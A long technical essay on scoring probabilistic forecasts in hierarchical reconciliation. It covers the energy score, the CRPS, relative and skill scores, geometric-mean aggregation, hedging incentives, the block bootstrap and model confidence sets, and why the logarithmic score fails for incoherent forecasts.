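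Smaller errors in the correlation have smaller effects. If the true correlation is 0.8, a forecaster who assumes independence scores less than 4% worse than one who forecasts the true correlation, and one who forecasts a correlation of 0.4 scores less than 2% worse. With more quantities, the penalty for ignoring a perfect correlation grows but stays below 15%.

These limits apply when the true and forecast correlations are both between 0 and 1. If cantons are perfectly correlated, a forecaster who expects them to move in exactly opposite directions scores 22% worse.

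Pinson and Tastu found that errors in the mean and variance affected the energy score much more than errors in dependence did. Part of the difference comes from the error sizes they chose, since they plotted mean errors of up to about 15 standard deviations. They concluded that the energy score may hardly distinguish forecasts with different dependence.

They also warned that computing limits add noise that can hide small differences between forecasts. In a wind power application with 645 quantities and a year of hourly data, they could use only 10 scenarios per hour, and the calculation still took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores.

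#### Percentages and statistical tests

Ziel and Berk replied that the percentage change is the wrong measure. One reason to agree is that adding a constant to every score changes the percentages but leaves all comparisons between forecasts unchanged. If an evaluator added 10 to every score in the example of the two cantons, the 7.4% would shrink to about 0.5%, although the evidence against the forecaster would be the same. The relevant measure is the size of the difference relative to its random variation.

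Ziel and Berk measured this with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error. If two forecasts are equally good, a statistic above 2 or below −2 is unlikely to arise by chance. They repeated Pinson and Tastu's design with 512 outcomes and 16,384 scenarios per forecast, and compared the energy score with two other scores:

- The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's means, variances and covariances. For normal distributions it is equivalent to the logarithmic score.
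- The variogram score compares the observed difference between each pair of quantities, |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p, with its average under the forecast, and adds up the squared gaps. Its designers, Scheuerer and Hamill, intended it to be sensitive to dependence. It is proper but not strictly proper, and it cannot detect an error that shifts every quantity by the same amount.

When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the percentage change was about 5% for the energy score, 25% for the variogram score and 175% for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The test statistics were much closer together. For a true correlation of 0, the statistic reached about 4 at these forecast correlations:

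| Score | Negative forecast correlation | Positive forecast correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | −0.5 or lower | 0.4 or higher |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | −0.4 or lower | 0.4 or higher |
| Variogram score | −0.5 or lower | 0.6 or higher |

The energy score was therefore almost as powerful as a score designed for normal distributions.

Another of their experiments involved a person who showers at 6, 7 or 8 in the morning, causing one peak in electricity use at an unpredictable hour. One wrong forecast gave each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a peak, so it sometimes produced no peak or three peaks. Its distribution for each hour was correct, so the CRPS could not distinguish it from the true distribution. Another wrong forecast was a normal distribution with the correct means and covariances, which the Dawid–Sebastiani score could not distinguish from the true one. With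 32 outcomes, the energy score gave average test statistics between about 4 and 14 for all seven wrong forecasts.

These results needed large samples of scenarios. In a version with 16 outcomes, 16 scenarios per forecast were far too few for most of the wrong forecasts, and about 1,000 were enough for three of them. For the two hardest cases, even 16,384 may not have been enough.

Ziel and Berk also used real data on monthly airline passengers. They forecast 12 months jointly in 19 overlapping periods, with three versions of the same model. One drew the random errors independently, one made successive errors rise and fall together, and one made them move in opposite directions. The average CRPS was almost identical across the three, at 28.28, 28.32 and 28.29. The energy scores were 120.8, 197.3 and 203.2, clearly worse for the last two versions, whose dependence was badly wrong.

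#### Tests with financial data

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, fitted eight forecasting models to eight series each of exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices. They treated each model in turn as the true one, simulated 5,000 outcomes from it for each forecast date, and scored all eight models on those outcomes.

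On average across the eight models, the energy score was 1.23 times the true model's. The variogram score was 2.79 times the true model's for p = 0.5, 5.30 times for p = 1 and 78.13 times for p = 2. But Alexander and colleagues caution that a large ratio doesn't make a ranking reliable. The variogram score with p = 2 had the largest average ratio but also made the most mistakes.

They therefore also counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome. When the true model had correlations that changed over time, this happened in 31% to 32% of cases for the variogram score with p = 0.5, about 39% to 42% for the energy score, and 50% to 54% for the variogram score with p = 2. Even when averaged over 100 outcomes, the energy score sometimes favored a wrong model. They judged the variogram score with p = 0.5 the best overall.

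This is stronger evidence against the energy score than the percentages alone, because adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the error rates. But the wrong models differed from the truth in several ways, so the error rates don't isolate the effect of getting the dependence wrong.

#### Tests with few outcomes

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested 19 kinds of forecast error with only 30 outcomes. They measured statistical power, the probability of detecting an error, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. They set the size of each error so that the logarithmic score would detect it 80% of the time. This is a demanding standard because no test has more power than one based on the logarithmic score when both distributions are known.

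For forecasts that left out a positive correlation between all the quantities, the energy score reached a power of 50% only with 16 quantities and at least 8,192 scenarios. Its power reached 20% with up to 64 quantities and at least 512 scenarios. Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the energy score would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the logarithmic score. The variogram score did about as well as the energy score but was less affected by the number of scenarios. For forecasts that missed the skewness of the true distribution, the energy score's power was close to 5%, no better than chance.

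The researchers then considered a decision problem in which a manager of solar power plants decides a day ahead which plants to run and how much electricity to promise, and pays a penalty for any shortfall. The true distribution of real solar output is unknown, so they fitted a forecasting model to the data and treated it as the truth. They introduced three errors and calculated how much each would reduce the manager's profit. The forecasts covered 9,864 quantities, with 30 outcomes and 100 scenarios.

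| Error in the forecast | Loss of profit | Power of CRPS | Power of energy score | Power of variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every value multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The energy score detected the missing correlations every time, even though there were far more quantities than scenarios. It usually missed the added constant, which was the most expensive error. The test checked whether each score could distinguish a wrong forecast from the truth, so it does not show how the energy score would rank the three wrong forecasts.

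The studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The energy score can detect large errors in dependence, given enough outcomes and scenarios, but it often misses subtle errors when there are only a few dozen outcomes. Other sample-based scores have similar trouble. A small percentage difference in the energy score does not by itself show that two forecasts are about equally good, so evaluators should report the standard error of the difference.

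Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, still describe the energy score as insensitive to errors in the dependence between quantities. They recommend supplementing it with several simpler scores, each for a particular feature of the forecast, such as the total over a region. Ziel and Berk also recommend scoring single quantities and pairs separately, which helps to locate an error.

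### Series with large scales dominate

Euclidean distance adds up squared differences in whatever units the forecaster has chosen. Suppose the outcome for a canton is 10 thousand immigrants, a foreign population of 50 thousand and an immigration rate of 0.20. A forecaster who gets both counts right but gives a rate of 0.40, twice the true value, has an energy score of 0.2. A forecaster whose only error is 200 people in the foreign population has the same score.

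The choice of units can also reverse a ranking. For example, forecasts A and B are both coherent and contain one scenario each. Forecast A is (10, 52, 0.192), which overstates the foreign population by 4%. Forecast B is (11.5, 50, 0.23), which overstates both immigration and the rate by 15%. Because each forecast has only one scenario, its energy score is its distance from the outcome.

| Scale of the three quantities | Forecast A | Forecast B | Better score |
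|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in thousands, rate as a fraction | 2.00 | 1.50 | B |
| Counts in thousands, rate per thousand people | 7.95 | 30.04 | A |
| Each divided by a typical error (1, 2 and 0.02) | 1.07 | 2.12 | A |

When the rate is expressed as a fraction, its errors have almost no influence, and the score mostly reflects the error in one count. When the rate is expressed per thousand people, its errors dominate the score. In the last row, errors that are equally unusual for their series contribute equally to the score.

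Pic and colleagues warn that summing CRPS values over several series can also put more weight on series with larger scales. Dividing the total by a base forecast's score, as in the relative energy score, does not change those weights.

Unequal scales also make the energy score less sensitive to errors in dependence. If one of the two cantons that move together in the earlier example varies by 1 thousand people and the other by only 10, the outcome in thousands is (1, 0.01) or (−1, −0.01). A forecast that they move in opposite directions, (1, −0.01) or (−1, 0.01), has an expected energy score of 0.510, which is 2% worse than the 0.500 for the true distribution. With equal scales, the same error made the score 83% worse.

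Pic and colleagues show that a strictly proper score remains strictly proper if the evaluator first applies the same one-to-one transformation to the forecast and the outcome. Dividing each series by a fixed positive number is such a transformation, so the energy score is strictly proper with every scale in the table, and propriety gives no reason to prefer one. The evaluator has to decide which errors matter more, for example by using the typical size of past errors or the consequences of each kind of mistake.

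The scales must not depend on the forecast being scored, because a forecaster could then get a better score by exaggerating the uncertainty. In the earlier example of normal forecasts, if the evaluator divided each forecast's score by that forecast's own standard deviation, the true forecast, with a standard deviation of 1, would keep its expected CRPS of 0.564, while the forecast with a standard deviation of 3 would go from 0.831 to 0.277.

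## Why and how scores are divided by a base forecast's score

A CRPS of 600 people could be excellent for a canton that receives 30 thousand immigrants a year and poor for one that receives 800. Forecasters therefore divide a method's average score by the average score of a base forecast for the same series and dates. In reconciliation, the base is usually the forecast that the method started from, so the ratio shows whether reconciling it improved the score.

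### Calculating the ratios

Suppose a method forecasts n series on T dates. Biswas and colleagues calculate the relative CRPS in three steps:

1. For each series, average the method's CRPS over the T dates, and do the same for the base.
2. Divide the method's average by the base's average. This gives one ratio, rᵢ, for each series i.
3. Take the geometric mean of the ratios, which means multiplying them and taking the nth root:

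relative CRPS = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and then undoing the logarithm gives the same number. Here is an example with two series for one canton:

| Series | Base's average CRPS | Method's average CRPS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants (thousands) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Immigration rate | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.90 |

The relative CRPS is √(0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.85, so the method's score is typically about 15% lower than the base's.

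The energy score already combines all the series into one number on each date, so the relative energy score needs only one division:

relative energy score = method's average energy score / base's average energy score

Biswas and colleagues report this ratio only for simulated data, where they control the scales, because series with large scales dominate the energy score. For real data they use the relative CRPS. Some evaluations combine several energy-score ratios. For example, in *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, Girolimetto, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2023) forecast the Australian national accounts by quarter, half-year and year, calculate a ratio for each time scale, and combine the ratios with a geometric mean.

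Meteorologists usually report the same comparison as a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery give its general form:

skill score = (method's average − reference's average) / (perfect forecast's average − reference's average)

A perfect forecast has a CRPS and an energy score of zero, so the skill score is 1 minus the ratio. For example, a ratio of 0.85 gives a skill score of 0.15. The reference has a skill score of 0, and a forecast worse than the reference has a negative one. The usual reference is climatology, the historical distribution of the quantity. For the temperature in Seattle on July 4, this could be a smoothed record of past July 4 temperatures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office use skill scores as headline measures (Wheatcroft, 2019, *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*).

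### What the division achieves

The units cancel, so the evaluator can combine ratios for counts with ratios for rates.

The division also makes hard and easy series more comparable. Suppose immigration follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000 people in one canton and 100 in another. A forecaster who states the true distribution in both gets expected CRPS values of 564 and 56 people. By raw score, the second forecast looks ten times better, although nobody could do better in either canton. If the base forecast is a single number at the center of the distribution, dividing by its expected score gives 0.71 in both cantons. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations depend on both how predictable the situations were and how good the forecasts were.

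The ratio also helps forecasters decide whether reconciliation is worth the added computation and assumptions. A ratio of 1.02 means that reconciliation made the scores worse on average.

For a single series, dividing by the base forecast's average score never changes the ranking of methods, because every method has the same divisor. This also holds for the relative energy score. The division can change rankings only when the evaluator combines scores from several series.

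A ratio of 0.85 doesn't measure how much a forecast could still improve. Wheatcroft objects that a skill score measures progress toward a perfect forecast that no one can achieve. In the example of the two cantons, even the true distribution has a skill score of only 0.29. The score of the best possible probabilistic forecast would be a better reference point, but Wheatcroft points out that no one knows it in practice.

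### Combining several series

Suppose the base has an average CRPS of 100 on one series and 1 on another, and a method has 50 and 2. The method halves the score on one series and doubles it on the other. An evaluator could combine the series in at least three ways:

| Way of combining | Method relative to base | Base relative to method |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 1.00 | 1.00 |
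| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Pooled ratio (sum of scores / sum of scores) | 0.515 | 1.94 |

The arithmetic mean of score ratios can make each of two forecasts look worse than the other, depending on which one is the base. If a method halves the base's score on one task and doubles it on another, the ratios 0.5 and 2 average 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse than the base. If the two swap places, the base looks 25% worse than the method. This happens because halving a score lowers the ratio by 0.5, while doubling it raises the ratio by 1. Davydenko and Fildes (2013) point out in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* that arithmetic averaging therefore penalizes a method more for a loss than it rewards the method for an equivalent gain, which favors the base forecast.

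The pooled ratio passes the swap test, since 1.94 is 1/0.515, but it depends on the units. If the evaluator expresses the second series in units a thousand times smaller, its scores become 1,000 for the base and 2,000 for the method. The pooled ratio then rises from 0.515 to 2,050/1,100, or 1.86, so the method now appears worse than the base instead of better. The geometric mean stays at 1.00.

Only the geometric mean passes both tests, and a short calculation shows why. The geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means:

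relative CRPS = (geometric mean of the method's averages) / (geometric mean of the base's averages)

Swapping the method and the base inverts the relative score, so 0.80 becomes 1.25. Changing the units of a series multiplies both scores by the same factor, which cancels. Choosing a different base changes only the denominator, so it multiplies every method's relative score by the same number and doesn't change their ranking. With the arithmetic mean, the choice of base can change which method ranks first, as it does in the table.

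The same issue arises with computer benchmarks, where testers divide each program's running time by its time on a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace's 1986 article *How not to lie with statistics* recommends summarizing these ratios with the geometric mean rather than the arithmetic mean.

Davydenko and Fildes tested several accuracy measures on sales forecasts for 412 products of a European maker of household and personal care goods. Managers had changed 69% of the forecasts from the company's software, and the question was whether their changes helped. For each product, Davydenko and Fildes divided the average absolute error of the changed forecasts by that of the software's forecasts. They then took a geometric mean of these ratios, giving more weight to products with more forecasts. The result is a weighted relative CRPS, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute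 error.

The result was 0.90, an improvement of 10%. But the same changes raised the mean absolute percentage error, a popular measure in business, from 48% to 57%. That measure divides each error by actual sales, so a few months with very low sales can produce percentages large enough to dominate the average.

However, the geometric mean doesn't measure total loss. If the scores of 100 and 1 are both in people, the method reduces their sum from 101 to 52. An official who pays for every misplaced bed should therefore prefer the pooled ratio. The geometric mean also gives every series the same weight. Among the 81 series in the Swiss immigration data, a 10% improvement in the smallest canton's immigration rate counts as much as a 10% improvement in the national number of immigrants. An evaluator who considers some series more important can use a weighted geometric mean, which keeps both consistency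 properties if the weights are fixed in advance.

### Averaging before dividing

The evaluator should average the scores over dates before dividing, because averaging the ratios from each date would reward dishonest forecasts, even if the underlying scoring rule is strictly proper.

Suppose a forecaster believes immigration has a 0.5 chance of rising, and the base forecast gives a probability of 0.2. An evaluator divides the forecaster's Brier score by the base's, which is 0.8² = 0.64 if immigration rises and 0.2² = 0.04 if it doesn't.

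| Stated probability | Ratio if immigration rises | Ratio if it doesn't | Expected ratio | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.39 | 6.25 | 3.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 (same as base) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 0.059 | 1.38 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

The best report is 0.059, far from both the forecaster's belief and the base. The honest report looks more than three times as bad as the base, even though it has the lowest expected Brier score in the table.

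The cause is the divisor, which depends on the outcome. Dividing by 0.04 instead of 0.64 gives an error 16 times as much weight when immigration doesn't rise. The forecaster knows this in advance and protects against the expensive case. The same applies to any strictly proper scoring rule, including the CRPS. If g(y) is the true probability or density of outcome y, the expected ratio weights each outcome by g(y) divided by the base's score for y. The best report is therefore not g but a distribution proportional to

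g(y) / (base's score for y)

This shifts probability toward outcomes the base predicted well. In the example, the weights are 0.5/0.64 for a rise and 0.5/0.04 for no rise, so a rise gets 5.9% of the total weight.

With a ratio of averages, the divisor is the base's average over all the dates, and a single outcome has little influence on it. Suppose the forecaster faces the same situation on K independent occasions, with a belief of 0.5 and a base probability of 0.2 each time, and chooses all the reports in advance. The report that minimizes the expected ratio of averages moves toward honesty as K grows:

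| Number of occasions K | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.445 |
| 100 | 0.496 |

Murphy (1973) compared the two kinds of skill score for the Brier score. Both are improper. The version that divides on each occasion can encourage forecasters to hedge a lot, that is, to report something other than what they believe. The version for a whole collection of forecasts generally encourages only modest hedging and is approximately strictly proper for collections of at least 100. Gneiting and Raftery think similar arguments may apply to skill scores based on other proper scoring rules.

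The problem disappears if the outcomes cannot affect the divisor. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, explain that the Brier skill score stays proper if the evaluator derives the reference's score from other data, such as the event's long-term frequency in earlier years. The divisor is then a constant. If the evaluator instead uses the frequency in the test period, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample.

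Hedging matters mainly when someone optimizes the ratio. Training a model to minimize ratios on single dates would distort its forecasts. Training on the CRPS or the energy score itself and calculating the ratio only at the end avoids this.

#### Geometric means over dates

Taking a geometric mean over dates as well as series would not solve the problem. Suppose the base's error is always 1, and the method's error is 0.1 half the time and 2.1 the other half. The method's average error is 1.1, which is 10% worse than the base's. But the geometric mean of the ratios on single dates is √(0.1 × 2.1) ≈ 0.46, which makes the method look more than twice as good. The logarithm of the ratio falls without bound as the method's error approaches zero, so occasional near-perfect forecasts can outweigh large misses.

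The relative CRPS has the same weakness if each series has only one forecast date. In Davydenko and Fildes's experiments, the resulting bias shrank quickly as the number of forecasts per series grew, and was negligible above four. Their result is for absolute errors, and series with strongly correlated errors may need more dates.

#### Bias in short test periods

Ratios can also be biased when nobody hedges. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasting systems whose errors are independent and normal. Over N forecasts, the expected ratio of their mean squared errors is N/(N − 2), not 1, which gives 1.25 for 10 forecasts and 1.07 for 30. The system in the denominator looks better on average because a chance decrease in the denominator raises the ratio more than an equal increase lowers it.

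In practice the bias is usually smaller, because the method and the base are scored on the same outcomes and their errors tend to rise and fall together. Taking the geometric mean over series also reduces the bias. If two systems are equally good in the sense that any ratio is as likely as its reciprocal (2 as likely as 1/2, for example), the logarithm of the ratio averages zero.

### Weak and near-perfect bases

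A ratio depends as much on the base as on the method. Suppose immigration is normal with a standard deviation of 1 thousand, and a method forecasts the right center but a standard deviation of 1.5 thousand. Its expected CRPS is 0.592 thousand. The same forecast can look good or bad:

| Base forecast | Base's expected CRPS (thousands) | Method's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.564 | 1.05 |
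| Single number at the center | 0.798 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation of 3 thousand | 0.831 | 0.71 |

The ratio of 0.71 here reflects only a poor base, though it would be impressive in most published comparisons. For the same reason, a method with a ratio of 0.90 on one dataset and 0.95 on another doesn't necessarily work better on the first, because the base may have been weaker there.

The choice of base forecast can matter a lot, as a disagreement about inflation shows. Stock and Watson reported in 1999 that a forecast based on the Phillips curve, which links inflation to economic activity, beat a no-change forecast. Atkeson and Ohanian concluded in 2001 that Phillips curve forecasts could hardly beat one. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, traced the contradiction to the base forecasts. Stock and Watson's no-change forecast repeated last month's inflation rate,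 while Atkeson and Ohanian's repeated the rate over the past year. In the later of two test periods, the yearly version had the smallest mean squared error of all forecasts compared.

The ratio also depends on how the base forecasts were simulated. In the Australian national accounts, Girolimetto, Athanasopoulos and their colleagues generated base forecasts in two ways, by reusing past forecast errors and by drawing from a normal distribution. They used the forecasts built from past errors as the base for every ratio, but the normal ones scored better, probably because there were too few past errors to reuse. The ratio for a method that reconciles the normal samples therefore reflects both the reconciliation and the better samples. Dividing by the score of the same samples before reconciliation isolates the effect of reconciliation.

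Unequal sample sizes also distort the ratio, because the plug-in formula is biased. If the base has 10 values and the method has 1,000 from the same normal distribution, the ratio of their expected scores is 0.91, so the method appears 9% better even though the two forecast distributions are identical.

Jolliffe and Stephenson show that no additive proper score for yes/no events can give all unskilled forecasts the same expected score. A system may therefore have positive skill relative to one unskilled reference and negative skill relative to another. They suggest requiring a system to beat the best unskilled forecast, or reporting the scores themselves and comparing systems in pairs.

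A near-perfect base causes the opposite problem. Suppose a method lowers the CRPS by 10% on nine series. On a tenth series, which hardly changes, the base's average CRPS is 0.01 people and the method's is 0.1. Both errors are too small to matter, but the ratio is 10, and the relative CRPS over the ten series is 1.15. If the base's average is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. If the method's average is zero on even one series, the relative CRPS is zero, however badly the method does on the others.

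Evaluators can exclude such series by a rule they set in advance, or trim the most extreme ratios. Davydenko and Fildes recommend trimming 5% of the ratios at each end, which changed the result in their data only from 0.90 to 0.89. Small denominators can distort an arithmetic mean even more, and in the example with ten series it would be 1.81.

### Losses that a single ratio hides

A method can have a relative CRPS below 1 and still do worse than the base on most series. Suppose its CRPS is 10% higher than the base's on nine series but 95% lower on a tenth. Its relative CRPS is 0.81, which looks like a clear improvement. If the tenth series is a minor one that the base model handled badly, most users of the forecasts would be better off with the base.

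An average can hide poor scores on particular dates in the same way, because dates with large scores dominate it. Suppose a base has energy scores of 1, 1 and 1 in three ordinary years and 17 in a crisis year, and a method has 2, 2, 2 and 9. The relative energy score is 15/20, or 0.75, although the method did twice as badly in three of the four years. That ratio may still be appropriate if crises cause most of the harm, but an evaluator who cares about ordinary years needs to look at them separately.

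The simplest remedy is to publish the ratio for each series next to the overall figure. Biswas and colleagues map the ratios by canton and show that their best method improved on the base in every canton for immigration but did slightly worse than the base in some cantons for citizenship. It also helps to report the number of series with a ratio above 1, the largest ratio, and the raw scores in their original units. Wheatcroft argues that raw scores are generally more informative than skill scores, but this objection is weaker for the CRPS than for the Brier and logarithmic scores Wheatcroft discusses. The CRPS generalizes absolute error and has the same units, and Wheatcroft accepts that a 25% reduction in mean absolute error has an intuitive meaning.

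### Testing whether a difference could be chance

A relative CRPS of 0.97 may reflect a real improvement or a lucky set of dates, so the evaluator needs to know how much the ratio would vary with a different test period. No simple formula gives this variation, because the relative CRPS combines averages over dates, ratios, and a geometric mean over series that may all respond to the same events.

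#### The block bootstrap

To estimate this variation with a bootstrap, the evaluator draws dates at random from the test period, with replacement, until the sample has as many dates as the original. The evaluator then recalculates every method's relative CRPS on the sampled dates and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of each method's results estimates the uncertainty of its original ratio.

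Each bootstrap draw must use the same dates for every method and series. If a refugee crisis made all forecasts worse in one year, that year's scores then stay together, which preserves the dependence between them.

The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive dates because forecast errors often persist. For example, a model that misses a change in immigration policy may do badly for several years. Drawing single dates would treat successive scores as independent. Suppose the yearly difference between two methods' scores has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous year's, 0.25 with the year before that, and so on. Over 30 years, the true standard error of the average difference is about 1.7 times the one that assumes independence, so a test that ignored the persistence would find far too many significant differences.

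Short blocks cut off too much of the persistence in the score differences, and long blocks leave too few distinct blocks to draw from. In an appendix, Hansen and colleagues link the best block length to that persistence, which is hard to estimate. The Swiss data have thirty yearly forecasts, which contain only six separate five-year blocks, so any estimate of uncertainty from them is rough.

#### The model confidence set

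When many methods are compared in pairs, some pair will often appear different by chance. Six methods form 15 pairs, for example, so if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there are 15 chances for one to occur. Hansen and colleagues developed the model confidence set, a group of methods that contains the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, much as a confidence interval contains the true value of a number. According to Barde, an advantage over earlier tests is that the user doesn't have to choose a benchmark in advance.

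The procedure first tests whether all the methods are equally good. If the test rejects this, the evaluator removes the worst method and tests the rest again. This repeats until the test does not reject, and the remaining methods form the set.

Biswas and colleagues apply a version of this to the relative CRPS:

1. Calculate the difference in relative CRPS for each pair of methods, and divide it by its standard error from the block bootstrap.
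2. Take the largest of these values, ignoring the sign.
3. Use the bootstrap to find how large this maximum would usually be if the methods were equally good. To do this, subtract the observed difference from each bootstrap difference, so that the remaining variation is due to chance.
4. If the observed maximum exceeds the 95% quantile of the bootstrap maxima, remove the method with the largest standardized disadvantage against any other, and start again with the rest.

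For example, suppose the base has a relative CRPS of 1.00, method A has 0.93 and method B has 0.91. The standard errors of the differences are 0.02 between the base and A, 0.03 between the base and B, and 0.015 between A and B. The standardized differences are then 3.5, 3.0 and 1.3. If the threshold for three methods is 2.3, the test rejects equality and the evaluator removes the base. For A and B alone, the threshold may be about 2.0, which is above their standardized difference of 1.3, so both stay in the set even though B has the lower score.

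The process stops at the first test that does not reject, so false alarms do not accumulate as they usually do over repeated tests. Hansen and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the probability of removing any of the best methods is at most the level of the individual tests. If there is a single best method, the probability that it is the only one left approaches 1 as the data grow.

The set is large when there are few data, which Hansen and colleagues consider a strength because its size reflects how little information the data contain. A method stays in the set if there is not enough evidence to rule it out as the best, so the methods in the set are not necessarily equally good. On Australian tourism data, for example, Biswas and colleagues' best method had a relative CRPS of 0.97, but the base forecast also stayed in the set.

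The original procedure compares average losses, while Biswas and colleagues compare relative CRPS values, so their result also depends on how well the bootstrap captures the variation of a ratio. This variation depends on the base. Changing the base multiplies all the relative CRPS values in an artificial test period by the same factor, but that factor differs between artificial periods. The methods keep the same ranking in the real data, but the standard errors, and therefore the set, can change. Comparing the logarithms of the relative CRPS values would avoid this, because the base cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from another.

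## Scoring incoherent and coherent forecasts side by side

Reconciliation replaces an incoherent base forecast with a coherent one, and the relative scores compare the two, so the scoring rule must work for both. The CRPS does because it scores each series separately, and coherence only constrains the relationships between series. Among multivariate scores, the energy score also works, but the logarithmic score does not.

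### Why the logarithmic score fails

Suppose two series must always be equal, and their true joint distribution is (Z, Z), where Z is standard normal. Every outcome then lies on a diagonal line in the plane. One forecaster gives exactly this distribution. Another gives the right distribution along the line but adds spread perpendicular to it, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second forecast is incoherent because the two numbers are unequal in nearly all its scenarios.

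The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. The true distribution has no density in the plane because all its probability lies on a line, which has zero area, so the evaluator has to use the density per unit length along the line instead. The position along the line is √2 Z, which has variance 2, so the expected score of the true distribution is ½ ln(2πe × 2) ≈ 1.77.

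The incoherent forecast has a density per unit of area. On the line, this density equals the true density along the line multiplied by the sideways density at zero, which is 1/(0.1 × √(2π)) ≈ 3.99. This factor lowers the score by ln 3.99 ≈ 1.38, so the expected score is about 0.38. The incoherent forecast therefore scores better than the true distribution for every possible outcome.

This happens because the score compares a density per unit of length with a density per unit of area. A forecast with any sideways spread below 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 scores better than the truth, and its score improves without limit as the spread shrinks. The evaluator could instead treat a coherent forecast's density as infinite, but then all coherent forecasts that allow the outcome would tie, however poor they were.

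In *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2020; journal version 2023), Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues proved the general result for linear constraints, that the logarithmic score is improper when outcomes are coherent but forecasts may be incoherent. Their proof uses the same construction as the example, with a forecast that is correct along the constraint surface and has a sideways density above 1 at zero.

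The same construction works for a nonlinear constraint. Suppose a forecaster states the true distribution of a canton's immigrants and foreign population, but lets the immigration rate vary around their ratio with a standard deviation of 0.01. The evaluator scores this incoherent forecast on the density of the two counts and the rate, and the true, coherent forecast on the density of the two counts alone. The incoherent forecast's density is higher by a factor of 39.9, so its log score is 3.69 better. If the evaluator expresses the rate per thousand people, the standard deviation becomes 10, the factor becomes 0.0399, and the same forecast scores 3.22 worse than the truth. The units of the rate therefore determine which forecast scores better. In the Swiss data, with 27 rates, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 would give the incoherent forecast a total advantage of about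 100.

An evaluator can still apply the logarithmic score to each series separately, because a coherent joint distribution normally gives each series an ordinary density. An evaluator can also use it to compare coherent forecasts with one another. Under linear constraints, the score for all the series then differs from the score for the most detailed series only by a constant, so both give the same ranking.

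Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework*, used the logarithmic score in this second way. If the base forecast is jointly normal, the projection that weights errors by their full covariance matrix gives the best expected logarithmic score of all projections. Wickramasuriya also repeats the warning against using this score to compare incoherent and coherent forecasts, and credits the result to Gamakumara (2020).

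### The energy score for the same forecasts

The energy score needs no density, because any two points have a distance between them whether or not they obey the constraint. Its strict propriety covers distributions on a line as well as distributions spread over the plane. In the example of the two equal series, the expected scores are:

| Standard deviation off the line | Expected logarithmic score | Expected energy score |
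|---|---|---|
| 0 (the truth) | 1.77 | 0.798 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.799 |
| 0.3 | 1.48 | 0.804 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.814 |
| 1 | 2.68 | 0.855 |

The true distribution has the best energy score, but a spread of 0.1 off the line makes the score less than 0.1% worse. The energy score penalizes incoherence only by the distance it adds, which here is small compared with the variation along the line. The CRPS does not detect incoherence. A good score therefore does not show that a forecast is coherent, and a statistics office that needs its published figures to add up has to impose coherence separately.

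Leaving out the totals can also change how the energy score ranks two coherent forecasts, as Panagiotelis and colleagues point out. For example, suppose forecast A is 1 thousand too high in one canton and 1 thousand too low in another, so its total is exactly right. Forecast B is 0.9 thousand too high in both, so its total is 1.8 thousand too high. Each contains a single scenario, so the energy score is the distance to the outcome. B scores better on the two cantons alone (1.27 against 1.41), but A scores better when the total is included (1.41 against 2.20). Panagiotelis and colleagues recommend scoring all the series.

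### Results with linear constraints

Panagiotelis and colleagues could not use the logarithmic score, so they tuned reconciliation with the energy score. Their algorithm adjusts the weights that combine the base forecasts to minimize the total energy score of the reconciled samples over a recent period. They tested it on daily Australian electricity generation, with 23 series ranging from individual energy sources to the national total. They used a small neural network to make the base forecasts and scored 170 one-day-ahead forecasts.

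They ranked seven methods on each day by energy score, from 1 for the best to 7 for the worst. The average ranks depended heavily on how they had simulated the base forecasts:

| Method | Independent normal errors | Past errors resampled jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecast | 4.54 | 3.42 |
| Bottom-up | 4.25 | 2.95 |
| Unweighted projection | 3.08 | 2.36 |
| Projection with full covariance | 1.94 | 3.36 |
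| Weights tuned on the energy score | 1.19 | 3.38 |

The other two methods, which come from earlier research, ranked last in both cases. The errors in this dataset are neither normal nor independent, so the base forecasts in the first column are badly wrong, and tuning the weights corrected much of the problem. With better base samples, the tuned weights did no better than the base forecasts, and a simple unweighted projection ranked first.

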